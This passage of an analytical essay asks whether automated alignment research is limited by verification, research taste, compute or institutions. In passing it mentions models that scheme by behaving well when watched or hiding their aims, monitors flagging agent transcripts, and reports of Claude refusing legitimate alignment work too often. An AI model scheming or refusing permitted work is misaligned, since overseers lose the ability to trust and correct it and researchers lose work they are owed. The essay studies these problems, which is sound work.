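Most real judgements use both. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. The detail is evidence only because of what the detective knows about Bob. A superintelligent suspect could make up an equally detailed story, so the detail would prove very little.

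A long report with careful tables used to suggest that someone had spent weeks on the work, but an AI agent can now produce one in an hour. People reviewing a colleague's paper can also look mainly for honest mistakes, because they usually know the colleague was trying to get it right. They know less about whether an AI system was trying to do so.

Agents leave better records than people, which makes some evidence about the process easy to collect. In one project that MechEvalAgent assessed, the human assessors criticised the research agent for switching models without giving a reason, but the code showed that it switched only after the first model failed to load. Mini-papers that the system freezes before a result comes in, and held-out data that agents can't read, also provide evidence about the process, because they rule out some ways of getting a good-looking result. A record of how many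 planted faults a reviewing system has caught is useful for the same reason.

Judging a process instead of each output can greatly reduce the amount of checking, since one judgement covers everything the process produces. A mistake in that judgement also affects everything it produces. A good record on short experiments may not apply to long ones, and it may not apply at all once the developer replaces the model. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming model could behave well whenever it expected people to be collecting evidence about it.

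Even a model that sincerely tries to do good research can be wrong in the way Bowkis and colleagues fear. If it learned what good research looks like from reviewers who share a blind spot, it will have the same blind spot, and inspecting its motives won't reveal it.

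## Cases where ideas, compute or institutions are the limit

Easier checking helps only if checking is what limits the research. Some researchers think alignment is limited by something else, such as poor judgement about what to study, a concept nobody has found yet, too little compute, or organisations' inability to use the tools they already have. A laboratory that lacks judgement should hire senior researchers, while one that lacks compute would gain little from better review software.

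### Choosing the next step

"Research taste" is the ability to pick problems that matter and drop approaches that lead nowhere. Anthropic thinks people still have more of it than models do, and has tried to measure how fast models are catching up. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track, for a total of 129. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

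Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview managed 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this does not mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than the company's researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good at choosing, and their good and bad choices fall at random. The model will then win 75% of comparisons against the worse half of the researcher's choices and 25% against the better half. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20%. Both of Anthropic's figures are lower than equal skill would give in this example. The comparison is rough because the two sets were not exact halves, but it suggests that the researchers were still somewhat ahead.

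Another difficulty is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's approach had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have. The low score on the second set at least shows that the judge did not simply prefer whatever Claude proposed.

The comparison between models is fairer, since all were tested on the same moments. The rise of 13 points in about five months is roughly twice the standard error for samples of this size, so it is probably real. Anthropic suggests that taste may be an ordinary capability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

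Taste overlaps with checking more than the debate suggests. Anthropic counts judging which results to trust as part of taste, and this is also part of verification. Even choosing a problem is partly an early check, made before anyone spends money on an experiment. If experiments are cheap and a score reliably identifies the good ones, a group can run them all and needs little taste. That was roughly the situation in the August training study, where starting from human ideas did not help the agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* restricts its conclusions to tasks that public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, and taste should matter more for other tasks.

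A group can track what happens to its results to learn whether it is limited by its choice of problems or by checking. If the results are confirmed but nobody builds on them or changes a decision because of them, the group is choosing the wrong problems. If results that would matter go unchecked, or turn out to be wrong after others have used them, the group needs better checking.

### How much of the work people still steer

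Two companies have published figures on how much AI development their models can do with little direction. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of the research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and where their computing power goes. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured AI's share of the research. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI.

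By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The sample comes from written records, so it may miss decisions that people made in conversation, probably including many about what to work on.

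Google DeepMind's account in October was more cautious. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, and attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, two of the rival explanations considered here. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the situation may have partly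 changed in those six weeks.

The 26% counts tasks and the 88% counts code changes, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. Both figures cover AI development in general, with no separate figure for alignment. The larger problem in using them to judge what limits research is that "steering" could mean several things. An engineer who steps in may be choosing a better direction, supplying a fact the agent lacked, or catching a mistake, and only the last is checking. A laboratory could find out which is most common by recording the reason for each intervention.

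Anthropic's oversight figures show that human reviewers are scarce for at least one kind of checking. IT之家 reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and pass roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, to people. These reviewers are looking for dangerous actions rather than judging research, but if Anthropic can spare people to review so few flagged transcripts, it is unlikely to have many to spare for checking routine experiments.

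### Waiting for a concept

A more radical objection is that alignment lacks an idea that faster testing of existing ideas will not supply. Africa (2026) makes this argument in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, which divides research into four categories: running a specified experiment, open-ended technical work, turning a vague concern into a precise question, and deciding what the field should pursue. AI was already automating the first in March, and Africa expected it to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months. Africa thinks alignment is stuck on the third, and Africa's team says explicitly in three of its five research agendas that it has not found the right precise questions.

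An example is the word "persona", for the character a language model seems to adopt. It could mean a state the model tends to fall back into, a hidden variable that influences many of its answers, or a cluster of similar patterns in its internal activity. Each definition leads to different experiments. An agent could run any of them overnight, but the results will not help much if the definition misses what people were worried about.

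Africa expects AI to roughly double the speed of this work by acting as a sparring partner, with no larger jump before about September 2027. The evidence for that forecast is thin, as Africa says, since there seem to be no good benchmarks for the skill. Another of Africa's forecasts already looks wrong. Africa tentatively expected the automation of well-defined mathematics to lag experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, but eight months later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. That result still supports Africa's more general point that AI takes over work soonest where someone has specified the problem precisely and can check the answer easily. The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement in Mathlib, and Lean could check any proof of it, while "persona" has no precise definition and claims about it are hard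 to check.

The December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two imaginary new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate and produces some toy results. According to the essay, his visible output keeps him in the field, though he has made no progress on any problem that is likely to be a bottleneck.

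Alice is short of ideas and knows it. Bob has plenty of ideas and results but no way to find out that they don't bear on the problem, so his case is a failure of verification, specifically in judging relevance to safety. Agents would probably make a field of researchers like Bob more productive by their own standards. The essay may be too hard on him, because debate has since made judges more reliable in some experiments. Its author could fairly answer that those experiments used tasks with known answers, which are still toy problems.

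Both complaints also appear in surveys of opinion. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) reports on a workshop about alignment in settings where people and AI work together. Participants most often named insufficient theory of how people and AI interact as a barrier. That subject is young compared with human teamwork, which psychologists have studied for decades. Participants also said that it is difficult to ground research in real settings and that the field lacks shared infrastructure for evaluation. These are the perceptions of one group of researchers in one area, so they show that the complaint is common but not that it is right.

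Anthropic replies to such arguments that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models are now very good at this process. This account of progress seems largely right for AI capabilities, but it applies only partly to alignment. Developers can see what goes wrong when a model flatters its users, but they can't safely wait for a model that has been hiding its aims to get an opportunity to act on them.

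Wen and colleagues' second reply is that well-specified problems take up time researchers could spend on vaguer and riskier bets. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people have more time to look for the missing concept. This should help if laboratories give their researchers that time, and if finding concepts depends more on hours than on rare talent.

Africa proposes having an AI agent generate 20 possible formal versions of a concern for a person to evaluate, which suggests a way to test whether ideas are missing. Suppose a laboratory did this for "persona" and asked several experts to mark the candidates separately. If they all rejected all 20 for the same reasons, the field would be short of ideas, because its experts could recognise a bad definition but nobody could offer a good one. If each expert approved a different three, the shortage would be in checking. Africa seems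 to expect something closer to the second result, describing AI as useful for producing candidates but no substitute for judging which one captures the concern. Africa also thinks that new ways to check alignment claims, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a definition, would speed up conceptual work more than anything else. On that account, much of what looks to theorists like a shortage of concepts is a verification bottleneck.

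### Experiments that take days

Agents have done best where each experiment is short. In the August training study, they tried about 160 methods per failure in at most 240 agent-hours, or about one every hour and a half of agent time. They took 14.5 hours to beat the best human idea on jailbreaks, enough time for each agent to make about ten attempts. If each attempt had needed a three-day test, ten attempts would have taken a month. More agents could have tried more methods in parallel, but each would still have had to wait three days to learn from a result.

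*Takes on automating alignment*, a forum post from April, suggests that the number of experiments also explains the agents' success at weak-to-strong supervision, and that people could have beaten them by running as many. Nobody has tested that, but it is plausible, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800.

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for a long time. The runs in Anthropic's break-in incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and agents are taking on longer tasks every few months. Such failures are expensive to study if they are also rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p* to a rate *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

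7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

runs of each version of the model. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each run takes three days.

| Change to detect | Runs per version | Agent-days per version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 50% to 60% | 385 | 1,150 |
| Failure falls from 10% to 5% | 430 | 1,300 |
| Failure falls from 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 14,000 |
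| Failure falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 141,000 |

A team trying to make a model more capable can often work with about as many runs as in the first row. A team trying to halve the rate of a failure that happens once in a hundred runs needs about 12 times as many. At $4 an hour per agent, as in the August study, testing each version would cost that team about $1.3 million. Alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability even if both teams had excellent tests and equally good ideas. This gap exists because the failure is rare, and it disappears for failures as common as those in the second row.

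The experiments in automated alignment research might also need more computing power with each generation of models. A participant in the forum discussion *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* points out that Anthropic says it needs frontier models for its safety research. If that is right, adding more AI researchers will help less than people hope, because computing power will limit how many experiments they can run. However, Anthropic notes in its September figures that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model.

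Researchers can also reduce the computing power they need. Once they have a transcript of a failure, they can restart the model shortly before things went wrong, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which turns a three-day run into a test of perhaps an hour. This only works for failures that somebody has already seen. Researchers can also use smaller models. Africa describes Anthropic as favouring ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a large one. This saves money, but the researchers then have to check that the findings carry over to larger models. The April study had this problem when its method gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4.

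A group can find out whether machine time is the limit by looking at what its experts do while runs finish. If they are idle or have started on side projects, more machines should produce more confirmed results. If finished runs are piling up unread, more machines will only add to the pile. Machine time and checking are the same limit when the long run is itself the check, for example when a developer has to watch a model work for three days to learn whether a repair has held. Money can relieve this verification bottleneck by paying for more runs at once, though it can't shorten any single run. Money can't relieve a shortage of people able to judge a safety argument in the same way.

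### Organisations that cannot use the help

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to meaningful automated alignment research, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects an assumption behind many plans for automated alignment, that alignment research is limited by the capability of AI models and so will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

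Institutional delays matter because the critical period is short. If an outside evaluator needs three months to negotiate access to a model, that takes up a quarter to a half of the period. A more capable model wouldn't make the lawyers on either side agree much faster, so this kind of institutional capacity has to exist before the period begins.

Several barriers of this kind are already visible. Africa reports that Anthropic identified a lack of context and tools as the remaining obstacles to handing more work to Claude, and responded with shared documents and tooling. Those obstacles are fairly easy to fix. Africa also mentions that theory research posts are hard to fill and that Claude refuses legitimate alignment work too often. All of this comes from conversations that Africa summarises, so it is better evidence that such barriers exist than of how serious they are.

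Access for outside evaluators is a harder problem. METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on Anthropic's own information. In the same month, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to data and systems comparable to what its own risk assessors have. If that happens, outsiders will be able to do checks that they know how to run but currently lack the access for.

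Incentives can also stop an organisation from acting on what it knows. That may be why Anthropic released the more usable version of Mythos 5 despite its slightly worse alignment scores. But the difference in scores was too small to be sure of, so either better measurement or a rule that gave any doubt about alignment more weight than convenience might have changed the decision. Anthropic later regretted the release, but that doesn't show which of these it lacked.

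One reply to the position paper is that AI could help with institutional work too. Agents can prepare documentation, build secure environments for outside evaluators and track which results nobody has replicated. Anthropic, which reports far more new ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue, thinks that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill for an organisation. An informative case would be a group that receives a much better model and changes nothing else. If its confirmed results rose sharply, capability would have been the limit. Anthropic's coding-tool team is not such a case because it improved its models and reorganised its review process at the same time.

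Institutional limits and verification bottlenecks are hardest to tell apart when nobody checks a result because nobody has a reason to. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an outside check. Such checks may be too difficult, or careers and funding may reward new papers rather than replications. A funder could find out by offering to pay well for checks. Competent people would very likely offer to rerun published code, and the backlog would shrink. If the funder instead asked for judgements on whether the evidence shows that a model is not scheming, it might get plenty of applicants and still have no way to tell which of them were right.
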